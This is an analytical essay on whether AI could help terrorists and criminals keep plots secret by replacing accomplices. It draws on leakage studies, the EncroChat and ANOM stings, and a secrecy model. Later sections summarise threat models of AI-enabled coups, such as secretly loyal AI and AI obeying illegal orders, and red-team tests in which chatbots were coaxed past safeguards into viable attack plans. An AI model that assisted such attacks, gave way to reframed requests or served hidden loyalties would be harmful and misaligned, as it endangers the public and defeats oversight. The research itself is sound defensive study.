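Many plotters were bad at what they did, which is odd if the information was already available. Michael Kenney, a political scientist, spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he explains this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge, which he gives Greek names. *Techne* is technical knowledge that someone can write down in steps. It is the same everywhere, and people can learn it from a manual or at a training camp. *Métis* is the practical skill that comes from doing a thing repeatedly in a particular place.

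Militants often had education, training or combat experience but lacked the practical skills their plots required. The men behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, but they lacked the skill of the 2005 London bombers, whom Kenney calls petty criminals. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots, but they struggled to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English or finish flight training. Al-Qaeda gave the pilots' roles to men who had lived in Germany for years. The Madrid train bombers of 2004, by contrast, had settled in Spain long before the attack, and several had experience in the drug trade.

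A chatbot can now help at any hour with some of what defeated al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, such as translating a conversation or explaining how a tenancy works. In 2001 a newcomer needed local people for that, and each of them was a possible witness. Plotters can now learn from a text some of what, when Kenney wrote, they had to pick up by living in a place.

Militants have to practise manual skills to become competent, and practice exposes them to neighbours and police. If they stay hidden by not practising, they remain clumsy and make mistakes that others detect. Kenney thinks this dilemma gets worse as the authorities become more watchful. Suicide attacks also make it worse, because the attacker's skills are lost when he dies.

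The two London attacks of July 2005 show how much practical skill can matter. On 7 July a well-trained team killed 52 people. Two weeks later another team attacked the same transport system and had nearly every other advantage, but its bombs failed because the men had not learned to prepare them properly. The Homeland Security Institute analysts suggest that one of the 7 July bombers may have dealt with a fault in his device that day. Such improvisation is close to what Kenney means by practical skill.

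Poor technique does not guarantee failure. Like plotters who failed, militants in the successful attacks on Britain and Spain collected traffic fines, behaved suspiciously when the police questioned them and travelled together on missions. Spanish police fined one of the leading Madrid bombers while he was driving back with the explosives, and let him go. Someone who studied only failed plots would have concluded that such a mistake was enough to stop the attack.

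Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether expertise and money are enough for a plot to succeed. This Japanese religious group, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had scientists and engineers among its members and income from legal and illegal businesses. It had also used chemical weapons before. Members had left their families and given their loyalty to the leader, Shoko Asahara, so they had fewer outsiders to confide in than most plotters do. The police had reason to expect more violence from the group, but Japan's police forces did not share what they knew, and nobody acted in time.

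Aum had therefore avoided almost every failure point that involves other people, but its weapon was still of poor quality and only partly worked. About a dozen people died, and more would have died if production had gone as the group intended. Its earlier efforts with biological weapons killed nobody, as far as is known. The institute's analysts allow that conditions on the day may have helped to limit the deaths, so chance cannot be ruled out. The staff understood the science but could not reliably turn it into a product.

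A tool that only repeated the scientific literature would have been nearly useless to a group like that, but one that could work out why a process kept going wrong might have helped a good deal. Technical failure is also limited comfort, since Aum's weapon only partly worked and still killed people and injured many more.

### How often attackers tell someone

In several of these cases, people outside the plot learned of it because a plotter told them or showed them something. Researchers have measured how common such leakage is, mostly among people who act alone. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, views or intentions beforehand. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 cases from Europe and North America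 in more detail, using 198 variables. Most of these cases came from Gill's dataset. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2023) used court records on 31 people in the United States who were inspired by Islamic State. It applies the term "lone" loosely, since 19 of the 31 had one or two partners.

| Study | Cases | Extremist views | Intent to attack | Details of the plan |
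|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 | 86% | about 33% | 26% |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 | 74% | 81% | 65% |

The table gives the share of cases in which attackers or would-be attackers revealed each thing, or others knew of it. In all three studies, most of these people made their views known. The figures for intentions and plans vary widely, probably in large part because the studies used different definitions. Gill and colleagues recorded what other people knew, including what family and friends knew of the attacker's intent. Schuurman and colleagues recorded what the attacker communicated, and separated a vague wish to kill somebody from a specific plan. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found leakage in only 46 per cent of the European lone actors it examined, and visible changes in behaviour in 34 per cent.

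Schuurman and colleagues were most surprised by how little these people did to hide. Only 26 per cent took any known measures to keep the plot secret, although the sources had no information on another 18 per cent. The figure may be too low for lone attackers in general, because the researchers picked cases with plenty of information about the planning, and secretive people leave less of it. The same bias would inflate the leakage figures.

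Leakage also tends to begin early. On average, people in this sample started voicing their convictions before they began most of their preparations, often months or years before the attack. So a friend or relative might hear something worrying before the plotter needs any technical advice.

In Rose and Morrison's sample, telling people about a plot seems to make an attack less likely. Of the 26 people who leaked, two went on to start an attack, compared with three of the five who did not leak. But the FBI had been in contact with 22 of the 26 and with none of the five. Many of those who leaked had confided in an undercover agent or informant they took for a fellow supporter. Rose and Morrison ask whether talking to a supposed ally is leakage or simply planning. Leaving those conversations out would remove only four of the 26, because most of the others had also talked to the public, friends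 or family.

In Schuurman's sample, by contrast, 86 per cent revealed their views, yet 74 per cent went on to attack, so at least 60 per cent did both. Voicing extreme opinions is common and rarely leads to violence, so it gives the police only weak evidence of a plot. A specific plan is much better evidence, and when Jensen and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful plots, they found lower odds of success among people who had expressed a threat.

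School attacks show the same thing among much younger people. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the US Secret Service examined 67 averted plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018, involving 100 students. In every case a member of the community noticed something and came forward. Friends, classmates and other young people most often saw or heard the plotters' communications about the attack. A sample of averted plots can't show that talking causes failure, and an earlier Secret Service study found that most attackers who carried out their plans had also communicated their intentions. The two groups differed partly in whether anyone who heard acted on it in time.

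Sometimes people report a potential attacker and the attack still happens. In 2024 a 17-year-old in Southport, in northern England, attacked a children's dance class with a knife and killed three girls. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, he had a history of violence, and others had referred him three times to government programmes for preventing extremism. He had been conspicuous for years, and the failure lay with the institutions that received the warnings.

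### Why people disclose

Plotters who talk about their plans seldom do so because they lack information. Anybody planning a murder knows that telling people about it is dangerous. Schuurman and colleagues attribute the exposure of lone actors to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy, and of these only inexperience has much to do with knowledge.

Rose and Morrison found that people mostly declared their support for Islamic State publicly, in writing and online. They were much more likely to share intentions and details with supposed sympathisers, and to do so by word of mouth. Of those who leaked details of a plan, only 35 per cent did so online. Rose and Morrison suggest that people may make public declarations because they want to frighten others or become famous, and may confide in private because they are anxious about the plan or need help with it.

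AI would affect these motives differently. A man who wants to be feared needs an audience, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not provide one. The Fort Dix group filmed itself and the 2006 plotters recorded speeches for the world to hear, and neither group did so because it lacked instructions. A very capable assistant might even lead such people to boast earlier, by making them feel like serious attackers sooner.

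Someone who is anxious about whether his plan will work might ask a chatbot instead of a friend. That would remove a witness if the conversation stayed private, but a conversation with a hosted model may not. The effect on a lonely person is harder to predict. He might find enough company in a chatbot to stop seeking out other extremists, and so meet fewer informants. He might equally lose interest in violence, or have his views confirmed by a chatbot that never argues back. The leakage studies can't settle this, because nearly all of their cases predate the wide use of chatbots.

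A chatbot also cannot easily replace the approval of other people. In Schuurman's sample, 62 per cent had been in contact with other radicals or extremists, and a third had mixed with leaders or authority figures in such circles. Twenty-nine per cent had help with their preparations. The researchers argue that hearing respected people call violence acceptable helps someone overcome the ordinary reluctance to commit it. If so, many would-be attackers need the relationships that expose them. Without those relationships, they might be harder to catch, but fewer of them might be willing to attack.

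### The encrypted phone networks

Members of organised crime groups usually have more experience than lone attackers and more reason to think about secrecy, because they plan to keep offending for years. Many of them paid for secrecy. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about €1,000 each, plus about €1,500 for six months' service. French police found that the company was running servers in France. In the spring of 2020, they worked with the Dutch to install software on the phones that copied users' messages. The company discovered this in June and told its customers to throw their phones away.

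Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in June 2023 that investigators had analysed over 115 million EncroChat conversations by more than 60,000 users, and that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests around the world. EncroChat's paying users had believed that nobody else could read their messages, so they wrote openly about shipments, prices and killings. Because they all used one service, detectives could collect in one place the kind of evidence they would previously have had to gather from thousands of separate phones and meetings.

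After EncroChat collapsed, many of its customers moved to a competitor, Sky ECC. Belgian, Dutch and French police broke into that service too. When they announced the operation in March 2021, Europol said that Sky ECC had about 170,000 users and that investigators had been following the messages of roughly 70,000 of them.

Some of Sky ECC's customers then turned to ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. After American authorities shut down an earlier secure phone company, Phantom Secure, in 2018, an informant who was developing a new device offered it to the FBI. The FBI arranged with the Australian Federal Police for investigators to receive a copy of every message. Criminals sold the phones to one another on personal recommendation, and Australian police said that a well-known fugitive had unwittingly helped the operation by vouching for the phones to associates. After the police moved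 against Sky ECC, the number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000. The operation ended in June 2021 with more than 800 arrests, after investigators had collected 27 million messages from over 12,000 devices.

EncroChat and Sky ECC users gave themselves away because they did not know that the police were reading their messages. No adviser could have warned them, because nobody who might have done so knew either. ANOM users were exposed mainly through their relationships. They trusted the phone because they trusted the person selling it, and they had no good way to check it themselves. Even experienced offenders can misjudge a tool they depend on for secrecy, and a hosted AI model similarly gives a company access to what its users write.

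The tools were still of some use to criminals. EncroChat ran for several years before the police got in, and nobody knows how many crimes its customers carried out undetected in that time. A drug trafficker who made his money in 2018 and never got caught may have found the phone well worth its price. The 6,558 arrests come to about one for every nine users, and some of the people arrested may never have owned an EncroChat phone.

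## Why secrecy is harder with more people, and what changes when AI replaces them

Every accomplice might tell an outsider about the plot, and accomplices also risk exposure when they communicate with one another. EncroChat's customers wrote incriminating messages because they could not move drugs without agreeing times and prices with other people. An AI that did the accomplices' work would seem to remove both dangers. How much a plotter would gain depends on how often accomplices give plots away and on what they contribute that an AI can't.

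### The terrorist's dilemma

As the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), leaders of violent groups need to control their members, but the messages and records they use to do so can also lead the police to the group. Company directors also need to control managers they cannot watch, but they can send in auditors without risking arrest.

Control matters because members and leaders often want different things. In an earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), Shapiro gives three reasons. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Members in hiding know less than their leaders about the political effects of an attack. And small, isolated cells can lose sight of their original goals and come to value action for its own sake.

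In Shapiro's model, the best target for the group's political aims is a point, θ, which the leader knows and the operative does not. The operative would rather attack θ − d, where d measures how far his preferences differ from the leader's. The leader can send a message about θ, but this raises the chance that the government will identify the group and stop the attack.

An invented example shows when a leader would take that risk. Suppose he values an attack on the right target at 100 and one on the wrong target at −50. If he stays silent, the attack has an 80 per cent chance of going ahead and the operative picks the right target half the time. An attack is then worth 25 on average, so silence is worth 0.8 × 25 = 20. A message ensures the right choice but cuts the chance of going ahead to 60 per cent, so sending it is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. But if the operative would have picked the right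 target nine times in ten without a message, silence would be worth 68 and the leader would do better to stay silent. Messages are also worth less when the leader and operative disagree strongly, because the operative then has reason to doubt what the leader tells him.

Real groups do take the risk of putting things in writing. Al-Qaeda units in Africa filed detailed expense reports in the early 1990s. A letter to one local cell in Iraq ordered it to stop killing people who were not spies, soldiers or police, and warned that otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets". The letter later turned up in an American military database of captured documents.

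Shapiro's book also draws on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups. In a largely admiring review, Marone (2014) raises one case that is awkward for Shapiro's argument. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised itself into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new "organizational technology", which he considers rare in terrorism. Marone questions what counts as such technology and whether it is rare. If better organisation can loosen the trade-off, AI might loosen it too. But the IRA did so by retraining people, so its experience is weak evidence about software.

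An AI that replaced an operative would have no grudge and no reason to steal from the group. A hosted model would still have limits set by its developer, and its refusals can frustrate a leader as much as a recruit's disobedience. AI helps less if the operatives are still human, because the leader still has to tell them what to do. If an assistant made instructions easier to send, the leader might send more of them, which could leave more evidence for the police to find.

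### Efficiency against security

The dilemma applies to money as well. A leader who keeps few records is harder to trace but easier to cheat. Research on organised crime describes a broader trade-off, in which frequent contact makes a group more efficient but also more exposed.

Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks*, argue that a group's choice between efficiency and security depends on how soon and how often it has to act. They compared a drug-importing network with the September 11 hijackers. Traffickers need regular income, so they have to keep dealing and communicating, while the hijackers were preparing for a single day and could go long periods without communicating. On this argument, AI that took over routine communication would help traffickers more than it would help a small terrorist cell, which has less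 of it.

Shared knowledge can also hold a group together. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to organize crime*, model criminal groups in which spreading information builds trust but leaves members more exposed to the police. The best structure may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on the balance between trust and exposure. Their *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008) extends the idea to terrorist groups that adapt their structure to what the authorities can extract from detainees. Plotters who know little about one another lose less when the police catch one of them, but they also work together less well.

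The most detailed evidence comes from American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, which secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* summarises a 1993 study in which the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner examined how the structure of the price-fixing networks affected convictions. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, and the study concentrated on switchgear, transformers and turbines.

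Baker and Faulkner found that the need to hide was the main influence on the networks' structure, but that complicated products forced people to meet. Fixing prices for switchgear and transformers took little information, and those networks were loose. Turbines were more complex, and the executives who fixed their prices formed a tighter, more centralised group. Executives with more direct contacts were more likely to be found guilty, presumably because each contact was a possible witness.

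Price meetings had become a "way of life" in the industry by the late 1950s, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. In February 1961 a judge jailed seven executives, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million.

AI may be able to replace accomplices who are there to do work, but not those whose participation the crime requires. Software could have done the turbine executives' calculations and perhaps made some of their meetings unnecessary, but it could not have replaced the rival companies, because price-fixing needs competitors to agree.

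### A formula for leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. For a group of constant size, his formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability that the conspiracy has been exposed after t years. N is the number of people who know about it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody exposes it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the part in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats that chance as a constant rate of leaks and leaves out discovery by outsiders.

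To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
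|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a conspiracy could involve at most 2,531 people and keep its risk of exposure to 5 per cent over five years. The limit was 1,257 people over ten years and 125 over a century.

The estimates of p are rough. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 people knew, the leak rate would be 30 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers on purpose, because they make conspirators look better at keeping secrets and so make the conspiracy theories more plausible.

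Grimes also had to correct his mathematics, and within weeks he published a *Correction* (2016). The original formula multiplied the current rate of leaks by the time elapsed, which works only if the number of conspirators stays the same. In an example where they gradually died off, the probability of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, so the probability never falls. Grimes said his conclusions were unchanged, because he had based them on groups of constant size. He used the corrected model and essentially the same leak rate again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

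Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* endorsed the journalist Martin Robbins's complaint that a basic error at the start had thrown off Grimes's whole model, but accepted that secrets are more likely to come out with more people and more time. A philosophical critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, calls the study "seriously flawed in multiple ways" and points out that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes had acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make p too high, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed this.

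Even after the correction, the formula oddly limits leaks to an average of one a year, however many people are involved, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. Even a conspiracy of ten million would take about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. The limit hardly matters for small groups.

The constants don't fit small groups of terrorists. Even at the FBI scandal's rate, five plotters would have only a 0.06 per cent chance of exposure over six months, yet outsiders stopped most of the plots in START's data. Government agency staff have salaries and legal protection, and no detectives are looking for them, so the value of p for terrorists needs to be much higher. Nobody has measured it well.

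### Five plotters or one

Suppose each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it in any month, and one exposure ends it. The chance that five people keep the secret for six months is 0.95 to the power of 30 (five people times six months), or about 21 per cent, so the plot has a 79 per cent chance of exposure. For one person, the chance of exposure over the same six months is 26 per cent.

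Now suppose that AI does the work of the other four, and that the company running it might notice and alert the police.

| Provider's monthly chance of exposing the plot | One person's chance of exposure over six months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 18.5% | 79% |
| 30% | 91% |

Replacing four members with an AI provider no longer makes the plot safer once the provider's chance of exposing it reaches about 19 per cent a month. The four members, at 5 per cent each, had a combined monthly chance of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. This break-even point depends on how likely each member was to expose the plot, but not on how long the plot lasts. If each member's monthly chance were 1 per cent, the break-even point would be 4 per cent, and if it were 10 per cent, the break-even point would be 34 per cent.

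The number of people AI replaces matters just as much. If it can do the work of only two of the five, the remaining three still have a 60 per cent chance of exposing the plot over six months, even if the AI provider isn't monitoring use.

The advantage also shrinks if the lone plotter takes longer. Someone who needed 30 months to do what five people could do in six months would have the same 79 per cent chance of exposure, because both plots involve 30 person-months of risk.

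### When members do not leak independently

The example assumes, as Grimes does, that members leak independently, so one member's carelessness doesn't make another's more likely. Some real groups are probably more careful than others. Suppose half have a monthly chance of 1 per cent per member, and the other half 9 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but now only 60 per cent of five-person plots come out within six months, because most of the careful groups keep their secret. The figure for lone plotters is almost unchanged at 25 per cent. Cutting the group to one person therefore reduces the risk of exposure by less, and the provider's break-even chance falls from 19 per cent to about 10 per cent.

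A shared weakness further reduces the gain from involving fewer people. If all the danger comes from a compromised phone that everyone uses, a group of five is no more exposed than a single user. Replacing people with AI could create such a weakness. Four human accomplices might each know part of a plan, but one AI provider could hold a record of all of it. A detection method that worked on one customer might also work on many others.

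Other kinds of dependence make accomplices a greater risk to secrecy than the example implies. Five people form ten pairs, and each pair may need to meet or exchange messages. If the risk comes mainly from those contacts, it grows faster than the number of members, and a person working alone avoids that part of it.

The 5 per cent monthly chance of exposure may change when a plotter has no accomplices. Accomplices can warn one another against careless talk, and an anxious plotter can confide in them. A lone plotter might confide in outsiders instead. If his monthly chance of exposure rose from 5 to 23 per cent, he would be no safer than the group of five. The plot datasets differ on whether lone plotters succeed more often, which would be surprising if working without accomplices brought a large and dependable advantage.

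### Seizing power without the cooperation of many

Secrecy improves more when AI replaces hundreds of people than when it replaces four. If each person in a conspiracy has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each month, a conspiracy of 500 people has about a one in 400 chance of staying secret for a year, while a conspiracy of five has a 94 per cent chance.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or tell someone about it. If AI could do their jobs, a small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy.

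The argument has three main parts. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might openly obey one leader. They might appear to serve the public while secretly serving somebody else. Or a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Secrecy matters most in the second and third cases. Building a private army has always taken many people a long time, which makes it visible. If AI and robots handled design and manufacturing, there might be no workers to raise the alarm. Planting a secret loyalty in a leading AI model would also take a lot of technical work today, and colleagues would probably notice. But if AI systems did the research, an executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors.

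The plotters would not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some took only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. AI could also help a new regime last. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses Ghana, where the military needed the rest of society's cooperation for the country to function well, and eventually gave up power. He thinks very powerful AI would reduce a regime's need for that cooperation.

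All this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields and can control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. The robotics condition is harder to meet, given the weakness in physical deployment that Kempkey and colleagues described.

In the standard definition, a coup is an open, illegal attempt by elites within the state to remove the head of government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) concludes that AI systems can contribute to a coup but cannot carry one out just by coordinating. Somebody still has to use or threaten force. The paper also describes a quieter danger, in which officials keep signing decisions while computer systems determine their options. This might never produce an order that a soldier could refuse.

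Human disobedience has been valuable in the past. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control over nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for people to disobey. It suggests countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in charge.

Davidson and colleagues want AI to refuse illegal orders, though they admit that this is hard to specify when authorities disagree about the law. They also recommend that AI companies log and review their own internal use of AI, that militaries buy from several providers, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. A conspirator who uses AI instead of staff lowers his risk of exposure, and logging would restore some of that risk if he could not switch it off.

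### What accomplices contribute

A head of state might one day command a robot workforce, but an ordinary terrorist or criminal has no such prospect in the near term, so someone still has to collect materials, carry them and be at the target. Like Moutaux and the Fort Dix group, Noordin Mohammad Top needed things that only other people could supply. In early 2004 Noordin, who led a breakaway faction of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah, asked a mid-level leader for operatives, money and explosives. The man refused because he understood jihad differently.

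Skill is easier to replace, at least in part. Subrahmanian thinks one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorist groups is that it lets less-trained people do more. He also notes that fear of surveillance discourages these groups from experimenting and testing. With good advice, a plotter may need fewer trials, but he still has to acquire the practical skill that Kenney found many militants lacked.

Accomplices also give a plotter the nerve to act, as the approval of other extremists may have done for the lone attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied. A plotter who has promised friends that he will act may find it harder to back out. A chatbot might encourage him, but it would not face death or prison with him, as an accomplice would.

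Another person can also catch mistakes. An AI can check a plan, perhaps better than a frightened friend, but it has only the information the plotter gives it. It cannot detect that he has misread a street or is behaving oddly in front of the neighbours. A model checking a plan it wrote may also miss its own errors, and an agent working alone can carry them into later steps.

The invented plot shows how much of this help a person could lose and still do better alone. With no provider watching, working alone raises the chance of staying secret for six months from 21 to 74 per cent. The lone plotter is therefore more likely to succeed than the group unless working alone reduces his chance of carrying out an undiscovered plan to less than 29 per cent of theirs. If the provider has a 5 per cent monthly chance of exposing him, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. The reduction might be small for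 an attack that one person can carry out easily, but it could be total for one that needs several people in different places at once.

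## Tests of what chatbots give to would-be attackers

A lone plotter gains from replacing accomplices with AI only if the AI can do much of what they would have done. Researchers have partly tested whether it can by asking chatbots for help with attacks and grading the answers. They have also given volunteers difficult tasks, let half the volunteers use AI, and counted how many finished. The chatbots often gave useful answers, but in the main trials, which used models from 2025, volunteers with AI completed the hardest tasks about as rarely as those without it.

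### How often chatbots help

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports the widest test of chatbots' answers. The group put almost 2,500 questions, based on real terrorist uses of AI, to 27 models. It asked each question once, in English, and did not argue with refusals. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which the group calls "hedged compliance". About a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

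If none of the full refusals contained usable help, about one answer in ten was not a full refusal but gave little beyond what a web search would. Counting only refusals would therefore overestimate how often the models helped. It would also not measure how serious the help was, which Tech Against Terrorism considers more important than how often a model refuses.

The models refused around 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those in some other categories. Changing how a request was presented, without changing its technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Two models with their safety controls removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, these two had little effect on the overall refusal rate, since excluding them would raise full refusals only from 57 to about 61 per cent.

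The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots and published the results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. About 75 per cent of responses gave actionable help and 12 per cent discouraged violence. Gizmodo reports that the testers used accounts in the United States and the EU and ran each scenario twice per chatbot in each location, producing 720 responses.

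GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Claude, made by Anthropic, was the main exception. It discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, Claude produced more than 60 per cent of the test's discouraging responses, and the other nine discouraged violence in only about 5 per cent of theirs.

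The Center's figure of 75 per cent is much higher than Tech Against Terrorism's one third, probably in part because the two groups set different standards. The Center counted advice that an attacker could act on, such as suggested locations. Tech Against Terrorism counted only help that went beyond a web search, which is a closer measure of uplift. The groups also tested different models and asked different questions.

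Neither figure measures what a determined person could get by persisting after a refusal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested this in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms at the time. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that the investigators posed as ordinary users. They tested two platforms, chosen at random, on a mass-casualty bombing and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid.

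The requests set off safeguards on all four platforms, which refused, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards every time, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but nobody carried them out. The experts included a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They also advised on which parts of the plans investigators could safely check.

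ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. They also gave each platform only one scenario, so the results cannot show how the companies compare or how often such an attempt would work. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That comparison would be stronger if a second team had attempted the same plans with only a search engine. Faster planning also helps only plotters who lack a plan, and it would not have supplied the rifles that the Fort Dix group needed.

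| Test | How the testers behaved | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | Asked single questions and accepted refusals | Almost 2,500 answers from 27 models | About a third gave usable help beyond a web search |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Posed as 13-year-old boys | 720 responses from ten chatbots | About 75% gave actionable help |
| GAO | Posed as ordinary users and persisted after refusals | One attack plan from each of four chatbots | GAO judged all four plans viable |

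Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a deliberately conservative lower bound, because the test covered only 26 of 151 kinds of misuse and allowed no follow-up questions. GAO's experience supports this for chatbots' willingness to answer. The result is not a lower bound on the number of attacks, because someone still has to use the answer to carry one out.

### What volunteers managed with AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial that measured how much AI helped participants. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three that covered an intrusion from start to finish. Half of the participants could use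 leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates for whole chains were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that result was not significant either.

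Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. If this also happens in real plots, AI might increase the number of attempts more than the success rate, because people who would once have given up on the first day would continue longer.

Refusals slowed the participants down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. A safeguard that persistent users can get past may still delay them, and may discourage people who are less committed.

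The trial's main result went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. Participants in the earlier trial had struggled for up to eight hours using a chatbot.

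The models had improved, but they had also gone from giving advice to automating the work. When nobody is actively defending a system, there is now little difference between getting advice on how to hack it and carrying out the hack.

A chatbot's user still has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals should have hindered participants less than they would an ordinary user.

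The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

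The results are clearer for partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. They combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

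The participants were poor judges of how much AI helped. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why good answers did not become finished tasks

A chatbot's answer is usable if it would help a person who understood it, trusted it and could carry it out. To complete a task with a chatbot's help, a novice also has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes, obtain what the answers call for and perform every step well enough for the next one to work.

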